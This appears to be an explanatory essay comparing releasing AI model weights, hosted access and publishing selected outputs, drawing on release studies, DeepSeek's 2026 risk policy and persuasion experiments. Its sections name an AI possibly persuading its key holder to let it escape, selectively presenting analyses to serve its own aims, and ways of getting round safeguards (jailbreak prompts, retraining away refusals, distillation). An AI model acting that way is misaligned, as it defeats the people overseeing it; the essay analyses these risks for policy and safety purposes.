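# Releasing an AI model or releasing only its outputs: a comparison of two safety policies

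## What is handed over: a model, a service or a single output

After training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a company or laboratory has to decide how other people may use it. It can release the model itself, as a file that anyone with suitable computers can run, or keep the file and release only the model's outputs, such as answers, predictions, images or computer code. The choice matters for safety because a model that helps a chemist or a security engineer may also help someone who means harm. Researchers have argued about this choice at least since 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version, and studied the risks between releases.

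In a March 2017 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask described the choice for a powerful AI that is encrypted, with a human holding the key. The human could "unlock the AI itself", which would release it on the world, or unlock "just individual predictions". Trask said only that the second option "seems safer".

### Weights, runs and outputs

Most current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of one of these connections. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The finished weights are a very long list of numbers, which the developer keeps or gives away.

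A small and rather old chatbot shows the parts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, trained a Microsoft model on 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit, in three sizes with 117, 345 and 762 million weights. To run it, a computer loads the weights, takes in a question and calculates a probability for each of the 50,257 words and word fragments that could come next. A separate piece of code, the decoder, picks one of them and adds it to the text, and the computer repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. If $S$ is the question, made up of the fragments $x_1$ to $x_m$, and $T$ is the reply, made up of $x_{m+1}$ to $x_N$, then

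$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

The weights supply every probability on the right-hand side, and the decoder turns those probabilities into an actual sentence.

When asked for the boiling point of water, DialoGPT answered, "I think it's about 212 F." Someone who receives only this output has one fact, correct at sea level, and can't use it to get another. Someone who receives the model's weights can ask it any number of questions and train it further. When asked which animal has black and white stripes, DialoGPT answered, "A black and white striped cat." A developer who publishes selected outputs can omit this error, but publishing the weights gives others access to whatever the model would answer to any question, including questions nobody has thought to ask.

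### Three policies and two gates

In a *weight release*, the developer gives others a usable copy of the weights. The recipients may be the whole public or a selected group. For example, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that if a model is above a defined safety threshold but has clear scientific benefit, developers should let only researchers whose credentials they have verified download it.

Under *hosted access*, the developer keeps the weights. Users send requests and get outputs through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

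Under *output publication* the developer runs the model itself and publishes only outputs it has chosen. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an early case. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of protein structures related to COVID-19 without building an interface for them to use. Shevlane groups this with hosted services because in both the model stays on hardware the users do not possess. The difference that matters for safety is that the developer picks the questions under output publication, whereas users of a hosted service pick their own and the developer finds out what they want when they ask.

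Hosted access allows two kinds of control. An *access gate* controls who may use the model, and an *output gate* controls what leaves the system, answer by answer. Google's image-recognition service, an example from Shevlane, has elements of both. Google limited which customers could use face recognition, and the feature recognised only a set list of celebrities. If an access gate admits the wrong person, all of that person's requests get through. With an output gate, each answer is checked separately, but every check has to be correct.

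| | Weight release | Hosted access | Output publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | Each recipient, on owned or rented machines | The developer, or a host acting for it | The developer |
| Who sees the requests | The recipient, and not the developer | The developer, which can log and check them | The developer, which makes them |
| Who can change the model | Each recipient | The developer; users only as far as the service allows | The developer |
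| What the developer can withdraw | In practice, no copy already sent | Future access, for one user or for all, and particular abilities; no answers already delivered | Future publications; no outputs already public |
| What a recipient can do next without asking | Run any request, retrain the model, remove its safeguards, copy the file | Keep, use and share the answers received | Keep, use and share the published outputs |

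These policies do not exactly match older classifications. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API, downloadable and fully open. The hosted and API levels are both hosted access, and the last two are both weight release. Output publication has no level of its own and falls under "fully closed", where Solaiman warns that a developer can pick flattering samples, for instance by showing only an image generator's pictures of animals and human silhouettes.

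The table also assumes that each policy holds, which it may not in practice. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Giving the weights only to selected recipients carries a similar risk, because any of them can pass the file on. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable for that reason, though she still counts the gate as a barrier. Licence terms add little protection. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that military users applied Meta's models even though the licence forbade it.

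A developer can also apply both policies to one model. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) describes how Stability AI ran DreamStudio, a website built on Stable Diffusion, while offering the same model for download. Restrictions on such a website apply only to people who use it instead of downloading the model.

Wider permission also doesn't always mean wider use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what is available from what people can actually use. It estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had released, needed at least eight specialised processors to run, at an initial cost of $200,000 or more. Users could rent machines instead, and much smaller models ran on a personal computer. A hosted chatbot needs only a browser. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025), a talk on the same work,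 gave the example of an attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 after working on his plan with ChatGPT, OpenAI's hosted chatbot. The last row of the table therefore lists what a recipient is free to do, though most recipients can't afford to do all of it with the largest models.

At least one developer has written a policy that treats releasing a model's weights separately from offering it as a service. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for releasing its weights, published rules under which approval to offer a model through its website or API does not authorise releasing it for download, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). DeepSeek said it would test candidates for download with the service's protections switched off, because filters that run on its servers are not included in the download.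 The policy's status is unclear, because a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), found on 4 December that the document was no longer on the company's site.

### Software as information and software as a tool

Shevlane's chapter explains what makes the hosted options in the table possible. A file of weights is information that people can inspect, copy and share. It is also a tool that, on a suitable computer, can write the end of an essay or sort social-media posts by their politics. Debates about responsible publication had mostly treated models as information and asked which parts to disclose. Shevlane pointed out that a developer can offer *structured access*, his name for a controlled interaction that lets people use a model without giving them the information they would need to copy or alter it.

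Structured access requires two sets of controls. One set, *use controls*, governs who may use the system, for what, and with which of its abilities. A developer can build these controls into the software or the procedures around it. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want a language model to give medical diagnoses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. The second option is much more precise but hard to enforce on people who have their own copy of the model.

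*Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from getting round the use controls, either by changing the model or by building another one without the restrictions. Even if a developer carefully trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, once the weights are published a recipient can retrain it until it no longer refuses. Both gates of a hosted service are use controls. Users can't get round them by retraining the model, because the weights are on someone else's computer. Reproduction is harder to prevent, because a user can train a new model on the old one's answers. Shevlane suggests quotas on requests as one defence.

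Shevlane allows for structured access to a model that runs on the user's own hardware, with technical locks against alteration, but he calls it an uphill struggle. A developer that hosts its model can also narrow or close the service if it sees the model doing serious damage. Shevlane's shorter essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, ties this advantage to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that both Shevlane's scheme and Solaiman's leave the decisions with the developer, and critics object to that concentration of power.

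### Why Microsoft's missing code did not help

A developer might try a middle way, publishing most of a model but holding back the part that makes it dangerous. Microsoft tried something like this with DialoGPT. It released the trained weights and the training code but withheld the decoder, the code that turns probabilities into sentences, citing occasional toxic outputs.

Microsoft said on its code page that it could not provide DialoGPT's decoding script, but an entry on the same page dated 6 January 2020, about two months after the project began, listed scripts that outsiders had written to do the job. The project page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), linked to a ten-line version from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. DialoGPT used the same architecture as GPT-2, so many programmers already knew how to write the missing script.

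Shevlane argues that selective disclosure works for facts. A government can, for example, state how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other things secret. Selective disclosure works badly for know-how, because the same know-how serves good and bad purposes. DialoGPT's users could get no text without a decoder, but with one they could get all of it, including the offensive replies. No intermediate amount of information would have limited them to harmless uses. Shevlane concedes that people willing to find a decoder may have been more responsible on average, but he considers this a very imprecise filter.

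The case provides little evidence about how long a determined developer could keep a missing component secret. The worst outcome in view was an offensive chatbot, and Microsoft wrote that a major motive for the release was to let others study that problem, so it had little reason to guard the decoder closely. Shevlane's main point does not depend on this. If nobody outside Microsoft could have rewritten the decoder, researchers studying toxic replies would have been shut out along with people hoping to spread them.

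The same team also ran a live, invitation-only demonstration of DialoGPT with toxicity controls. This was hosted access with both an access gate and an output gate, so the team could admit a user and still block a particular reply. Releasing the weights without a decoder did not allow that.

### Cases that blur the line

Some outputs are themselves software. If a user asks a hosted model for a program, the user can run, alter and pass on that program without the developer's knowledge, as with a file of weights. The program is much narrower than a model, since one that sorts invoices will not answer questions about chemistry. But an output gate has to assess what the code will do when run, which may be hard to tell from reading it. Outputs can also be used for *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires the other's abilities. Bengio and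 colleagues describe how DeepSeek used answers from its large model R1 to train smaller ones.

Fine-tuning services let customers change a model without holding a copy of it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes what a model does, including what it refuses, and it is one of the main freedoms that come with a copy of the weights. Shevlane reports in his essay that OpenAI let customers fine-tune its hosted language model GPT-3 on their own data, and *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* notes that in August 2023 it offered the same for a later model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In his chapter, written while OpenAI was still planning the GPT-3 service, Shevlane proposed that developers vet each modification before allowing it. Fine-tuning through a service is still hosted access, because the altered model stays on the developer's machines and the developer can switch it off. But the developer can no longer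 assume that every user is using the model it tested, so it has to check the customer's training data, the altered model's outputs, or both.

The hardest case is the agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little human involvement. Bengio and colleagues describe scaffolding, the extra software that lets a model plan ahead, pursue goals and interact with the world. An ordinary answer has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it, but an agent's output may be a command that another machine executes at once, such as sending a message or deleting a file. The weights are as secure as before, and the developer can still see every request. But an output gate has to work before each command runs, because ending a user's access prevents further commands without undoing earlier ones.

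## Why releasing outputs one at a time might be safer

Trask wrote that unlocking single predictions "seems safer" than unlocking the whole AI, but gave no reason. *Cryptographic and auxiliary approaches relevant for AI*, a later summary on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, calls single predictions "a safer alternative", without the hedge. At least five reasons could support the claim. Each rests on an assumption about the output, the recipient or the person who approves the release, and each assumption fails in some fairly ordinary cases.

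### The developer can stop future outputs

A developer can shut down a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall weights it has already released. Shevlane thinks this matters partly because a model's effects can change after release, for instance when someone builds a complementary tool or more people start wanting to misuse it.

Being able to stop releasing outputs is most useful when harm builds up over many of them. If a model writes scam messages on request, for example, the messages stop when the developer shuts down the service. Stopping does little good when the first output is the most harmful. Suppose a developer publishes a model's answer to a chemistry question and later learns that it gives a workable route to a toxin. By then people have copied the text, which is as impossible to recall as released weights and much easier to store. Switching the model off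 still limits the loss to that one route, whereas someone with the weights could ask for others.

Being able to withdraw a model's ability is less useful once other people can download a comparable model. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that models with downloadable weights were less than a year behind the leading closed models. On that estimate, a developer that withdraws a leading model's most dangerous ability probably delays its spread by months.

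### Someone can inspect each output first

When outputs are released one at a time, a reviewer can read each one first. This isn't possible once the model's weights are released, because recipients produce outputs later and out of the reviewer's sight.

Inspection helps only if the reviewer can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is often doubtful with expert-level work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed data on four research questions and reached opposing conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an AI had written them. They judged some analyses on both sides of every question to be free of major errors. They agreed with each other only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

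The reviewers may have been right about all of those analyses, because several defensible methods can give different answers from the same data. This is a problem for a release decision because whoever runs the model can generate many sound analyses and publish only the one with the conclusion they prefer. A reviewer who sees only that analysis will find nothing wrong with it. A model with aims of its own could select analyses in the same way.

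### The recipient cannot train the refusals away

Users of a hosted model can't retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, unless the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Its refusals are still a weaker barrier than this suggests, because attackers can use carefully worded prompts to trick the model into answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report* update, sophisticated attackers who got ten attempts could bypass safeguards about half the time. Retraining is worse, however, because it removes the refusals from every later request, while a trick has to work each time and the developer may notice it and close the account.

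Some users can get dangerous help from a model without triggering a refusal. They can ask for harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous task and assemble them, or collect enough ordinary answers to train another model to imitate the first (distillation). This problem hardly matters when the developer publishes only outputs, because the developer asks the questions and outsiders can't trick the model.

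### The developer can limit how many outputs leave, and how fast

Half the time in ten attempts is a figure about quantity as well as about safeguards. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $P(10) = 0.5$, the chance of success on each attempt, $p$, is about 6.7%. An attacker limited to three attempts would succeed about 19% of the time, and one allowed fifty would succeed about 97% of the time. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attackers learn from their failures. A limit per account also does little against someone who opens twenty accounts. Still, a host can set some limit on attempts, which isn't possible when people run the weights on their own computers.

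Limits on the number of outputs also help when the harm depends on volume, as with spam or mass-produced propaganda. They help less when a single output can do serious harm. One working attack on a widely used program may be enough for a serious break-in, and even a quota of one output a day would allow it. Quotas also restrict honest users, and a laboratory with ten thousand legitimate questions is restricted more than a criminal who has only one.

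### A text does nothing until someone acts on it

Unlike a running agent, a text needs a person to act on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that human judgment can block many AI risks, because an unreliable system does harm only to the extent that it gets people to accept its conclusions or follow its advice.

The case for releasing outputs one at a time assumes that the person receiving them uses some judgment, and experiments give reason to worry about that. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model before answering again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. For some participants it was right in all of the early conversations, and for others it was wrong in all of them. When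 participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

The questions were so hard that students in a trial run got 47% right, about what guessing would give, so most participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. Reviewers who have to approve answers beyond their expertise are in much the same position.

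When an AI system produces code or a detailed plan, the output carries much of the system's effect, and the person who uses it may add almost nothing but the decision to start. Someone who runs a program can set off code they never read, and a plan can guide someone through steps they couldn't have devised. An agent's commands can take effect immediately, without a person deciding to start them.

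All five reasons also hold only if nothing leaves the developer's systems before the developer decides to release it. In 2026, models under test affected outside systems before any release, so both policies depend on secure containment.

### Persuading the person who holds the key

Commenters on LessWrong raised two objections to Trask's scheme, neither of which depends on encryption. One was that an AI that only answers questions, which writers on AI risk call an oracle, still has a human key holder reading its answers. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person, could probably escape by convincing the key holder to let it out, or by some less direct route nobody had foreseen. The commenters made an exception for an AI with severely stunted social skills and no other power over the key holder, which might be stuck.

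In the other objection, the commenter worried that an AI would pursue something other than what people want, not that it would fully understand what they want and then turn evil. Making the AI's outputs unreadable does not make its aims good, and it makes bad aims harder for people to notice. One reply was that an AI unable to read its own sensor data could not tell whether an action would serve its aims. Another was that Trask had wanted to stop bad actors from tampering with a valuable AI, not to solve the control problem.

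The second objection applies to any policy of releasing outputs, encrypted or not, because choosing among a model's answers does not change the model. A reviewer can reject answers that serve bad aims, but only if he or she recognises them. The first objection therefore matters here too, as does how easily a model can persuade a person.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements so far of AI persuasion. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a human or one of several leading AI models, chosen at random.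 A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. A persuader's effect is the change in agreement beyond the change in the control group.

| Human persuaders | How many | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
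| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had every encouragement. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and were free to research them beforehand at the researchers' expense. For the coaching, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. (The lead of 4.1 points uses only AI conversations from the coaching experiment; calculated in the same way, the lead before coaching was 6.0.)

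In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote and how fast. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and the accuracy of the claims mattered less. The share of false claims in a conversation also had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

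These results may not fully carry over to a reviewer who expects to be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and the participants had no duty to resist. Shifting someone's view of a policy by several points is also very different from getting a guard to break a rule. The study shows that AI can beat expert humans at persuading people who are not on their guard, but not how often a model could talk a prepared reviewer into a bad release. The effects faded from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this is little reassurance because a key holder has to give way only once.

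Two other teams tested warnings, with different results. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in political attitudes by about half. Telling people which way the model would argue had no clear additional effect. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

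In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book with help from a chatbot instructed to promote certain titles. Without a warning, 61.2% picked a promoted book. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted title, 55.5% did, a drop that could be due to chance. When participants used an ordinary search page that put promoted books near the top, 22.4% picked one. Participants may not have minded the promotion much, since they risked only a book they might not like. A reviewer of dangerous outputs should care more, but neither experiment tested people trained and authorized to refuse.

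Older experiments are more like the reviewer's job. A judge hears from one adviser and has to decide whether that adviser is arguing for the right answer or the wrong one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), dishonest human advisers deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges reached the right answer more often with dishonest AI advisers (87%) than with honest ones (74%), partly because the models of that time argued poorly for false claims.

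That protection is probably gone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges chose wrongly in 22% of single-adviser sessions, compared with 12% when two advisers argued opposite sides. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that a single adviser tended to raise judges' confidence whether or not the adviser was right, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor safeguard.

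These results suggest some precautions. A reviewer could read a short, fixed answer instead of conversing with the model, since Jones and colleagues found that conversations persuaded people much more than one-line hints did. A second model could argue against release. The developer could also mix in test cases with known answers and show the reviewer the results, because feedback taught people to distrust a bad adviser. Each precaution has some experimental support, but none of these studies tested them together on a trained reviewer facing a model that was trying to get something released.

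### When the argument holds

The case for releasing outputs one at a time is strongest when the question is narrow, the answer is checkable, the volume is low and the reviewer is competent. DeepMind's publication of predicted protein structures came fairly close to meeting these conditions. The developer chose the proteins, and each answer was a shape that biologists could compare with laboratory measurements. A request for a plan to improve a country's power grid is far from meeting them, because the answer could contain almost anything and a fault might not show for years.

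An answer is checkable if people can confirm it without trusting the model, as when a computer verifies a formal proof. However, *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) cautions against claiming that people have independently reconstructed every informal proof in OpenAI's collection. A true answer may still be unsafe to publish. A correct recipe for a toxin is more dangerous than a mistaken one, so the reviewer needs to ask both whether the answer is right and what a reader could do with it.

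Even a good reviewer gets worn down when there is too much to check. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines a system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. To find the flawed one, a reader has to check all 100 every day, and may still miss a subtle error. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem in research today, where AI can produce candidate solutions faster than experts can read them.

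A general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users meets none of these conditions. Its users may ask about anything, many of its answers cannot be checked quickly, and humans read at most a tiny fraction of them before they go out. Its developer can still stop the service, limit its use and prevent outsiders from retraining the weights, and the safety case for hosting such a model has to rest mainly on those powers.

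## Deciding whether the weights can be released

A developer can't recall published weights, so the decision about releasing them comes before the others. It has four steps: identify the harms the model might cause, test the model in the form an adversary could have, compare it with models whose weights are already public, and decide. OpenAI's August 2025 study of its gpt-oss models and DeepSeek's December 2026 policy show how two developers have approached this decision.

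### Naming the harms

A model can only be tested for specific kinds of misuse, so a tester needs to know who would do the harm, what they would need the model for and what stops them now. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for this. The tester describes a threat, asks how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope, and only then looks for evidence that public weights make it worse. Earlier studies of misuse had covered different parts of this procedure under different assumptions, which helps explain why they disagreed.

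DeepSeek's policy lists four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) explains that harmful manipulation means changing people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale by persuasion or deception. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, alter or shut down a model.

According to 智东西, a Chinese technology outlet, DeepSeek asks in each area what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. All three answers matter for a hosted model, but the last two are much less reassuring for released weights, because a malicious recipient can retrain the model's inclinations and run it without the safeguards. Inclination still matters for loss of control, because most people who download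 a model will leave its behaviour largely unchanged.

### Testing the model as an adversary could have it

刘 reports that DeepSeek tests every candidate for weight release in all four areas without the service's filters, since those filters don't come with the weights.

Further training can remove a model's refusals and also teach the model more about a dangerous subject than it knew on release. OpenAI tested for both before it released gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. In the method, called malicious fine-tuning, the developer acts as a skilled attacker and makes its own model as dangerous as it can.

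The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it hardly ever refused. They then trained it to be more capable in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while it worked on them. They trained it on these tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. For cybersecurity, they let it write and run code on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

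They compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3 and with models whose weights were public, including some from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI hosts o3 and had placed it below the "High" level in both domains under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for severe risks. In biology, "High" means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat.

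The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3. The researchers also compared it with models whose weights were already public, and concluded that it might add slightly to the biological abilities already available but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI released the weights, and the researchers wrote that these results contributed to the decision.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 tests whether gpt-oss is dangerous by a fixed standard, and comparing it with public models tests whether releasing it would add to the danger they already pose. A model could easily pass only one of these tests. It might be far ahead of every public model but still unable to help anyone make a weapon, or it might be very dangerous but no more so than a model anyone can already download. OpenAI's case for release was fairly strong because gpt-oss did reasonably well on both tests.

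The study has limits that matter for anyone who copies it. OpenAI's staff are better at training models than almost any attacker, so the result probably overestimated what an attacker could have done in August 2025. It is a weaker guide to later years, because the weights stay in circulation while training methods, data and tools improve. Solving exercises and answering test questions is also different from carrying out an attack, so a high score may overstate the danger. The scores may also understate it, because a person working with the model may get further than the model alone. OpenAI was testing its own product, although outside experts reviewed the method. The study covered malicious fine-tuning in only two domains, so its results can't be used to judge the risk of manipulation or loss of control.

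### Comparing it with weights already public

*Marginal risk is* the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a comparable model is already public, a new release may add very little risk, however dangerous the new model looks on its own. If a comparable model will be public in a few months, the developer's decision mainly affects the risk during those months.

A made-up example shows the calculation. Suppose that releasing a model's weights would add 3 units of expected harm a month, and that offering it only as a hosted service would add 0.5 units. Expected harm counts rare disasters in proportion to their probability, so a 1-in-1,000 monthly chance of an event costing 1,000 units contributes 1 unit. Suppose also that another developer will publish comparable weights in 4 months, and that from then on the first developer's choice makes no difference. If $h_w$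 is the monthly harm from weight release, $h_s$ the monthly harm from the hosted service and $d$ the delay in months, the harm avoided by withholding the weights is

$$A = (h_w - h_s) \times d = (3 - 0.5) \times 4 = 10 \text{ units}$$

The delay is the number people have tried hardest to measure. *Beyond the Binary* reports a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, that models with public weights trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2025 Epoch put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmark scores. The *International AI Safety Report* update estimates a lag of less than a year, which is consistent with the three-month figure and the lower part of the 2024 range.

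| Delay before comparable weights are public | Harm avoided by withholding (units) |
|---|---|
| 3 months (Epoch's average of October 2025) | 7.5 |
| 4 months (the example) | 10 |
| 5 months (Epoch's shortest estimate of 2024) | 12.5 |
| 12 months (upper limit of the safety report's estimate) | 30 |
| 22 months (Epoch's longest estimate of 2024) | 55 |

These lags are measured from the best closed models. A developer whose model is two months behind the leader should subtract those two months, which halves the harm avoided in the example. The decision depends on the lag in the dangerous ability, which may differ from the lag in general ability.

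A short lag doesn't by itself favor release, although people often argue that it does. Withholding the weights prevents some harm each month, but researchers and businesses also lose what they would have done with them. Suppose withholding prevents 2.5 units of harm a month. If the lost benefit is 2 units a month, withholding produces a net gain of 2 units over four months. If the lost benefit is 3 units a month, it produces a net loss of 2 units over the same period. A shorter lag reduces the harm avoided and the benefit lost in the same proportion, so it changes how much is at stake but not which choice is better. Withholding is better only if the monthly harm avoided is larger than the monthly benefit lost, and nobody has good measurements of either.

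The delay prevents more harm if defenders use it to prepare. Suppose they spend the four months repairing software, and comparable public weights then do 2.5 units of harm a month, instead of 3, for the following year. Withholding the weights avoids another 6 units of harm, which the simple formula leaves out.

The formula also takes other developers' behaviour as given. For example, two companies might have equally capable models, each expecting the other to publish in four months, while nobody else will catch up for a year. Each calculates that withholding would avoid only 10 units, but if both withheld, they would avoid 30. Each company's calculation is correct given that it can't make its rival wait, but the lag is short partly because both companies reason this way.

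### DeepSeek's three levels

Under its rules, DeepSeek compares each unreleased model with other models and assigns it one of three levels in each risk area. It doesn't use an overall ranking because, as Exame points out, a model can score below the leading models on broad tests and still have a worrying ability in one task.

| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
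|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model with public weights | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to that model or better, but below the leading models that companies keep under their own control | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, stricter safeguards and the approval of its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to those leading models or better | No release unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red line; the committee must also approve |

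The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. For L2 models, DeepSeek must also prefer safeguards that keep working after release and consider releasing in stages, 智东西 reports. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

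Under these rules, gpt-oss would probably have been an L2 model in biology, slightly ahead of other models with public weights but behind the best hosted models, so a company following DeepSeek's policy could have released it after the extra analysis.

The levels measure a model's position relative to others, so a model that is L3 today will drop to L2 and then L1 as other companies' models improve, without becoming any less dangerous. Each L2 release also raises the limit that the next model has to stay under to count as L1. A series of releases, each adding little to what was already public, could therefore reach a very dangerous ability. DeepSeek seems to have seen this problem, since its risk estimates must record a model's cumulative contribution as well as its marginal one. The estimates must also include the severity and likelihood of the harm and the sources of uncertainty.

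The red lines are supposed to supply the fixed standard that the levels lack, but it is hard to judge how firm they are. According to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says that they rest mainly on expert judgement in frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. 智东西 lists the size of the safety margin among the problems still unsolved across the industry. Outsiders can't check the margin directly because DeepSeek records it internally, but the company has promised to summarise the test results and the reasons for the release decision in each model card, the document published with a model. That would be a change, since such results are rarely published. The same Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading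 Chinese companies.

Liu doubts that companies will keep self-imposed commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interest. DeepSeek's policy hasn't yet faced such a conflict. The company has not said that any particular model fell under the L3 rule, and it says its commitment to public weights is unchanged.

### What other Chinese developers did in autumn 2026

Other Chinese companies acted before DeepSeek published its rules. In November 2026, the reporters Ding and Anderson described several of the companies' decisions, which followed a government proposal to restrict exports of AI tools capable of serious cyberattacks.

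Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, a marked change for a company whose Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. It did not stop releasing weights altogether. TechNode reported in a headline on 4 December that Alibaba had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, a smaller model. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, Z.AI carried out security reviews and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

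These choices affect different terms in the calculation above. Alibaba kept its most capable model on its own machines and so avoided most of the difference between 3 units and 0.5. Tencent and Moonshot tried to lower the monthly harm. Z.AI warned potential victims first, which gave them a chance to repair their systems before attackers had the model.

Together, the decisions may also lengthen the open-weight lag. Epoch's figures come from years in which Chinese developers published nearly everything they could. If several of them now hold back their best models, or publish them with weaker cyber abilities, comparable weights will arrive later in the areas where delay is most valuable. A developer that withholds a model because it expects comparable open weights in three months might delay them by a year.

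It isn't clear how much of this came from concern about safety. The export proposal gave the companies a legal reason to weaken their models' offensive abilities, and a company that withholds its best model can also charge for access to it. The effect on risk is the same whatever the motive, but a company acting for legal or commercial reasons may reverse its decision when the law or the market changes.

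### What can be built into the weights

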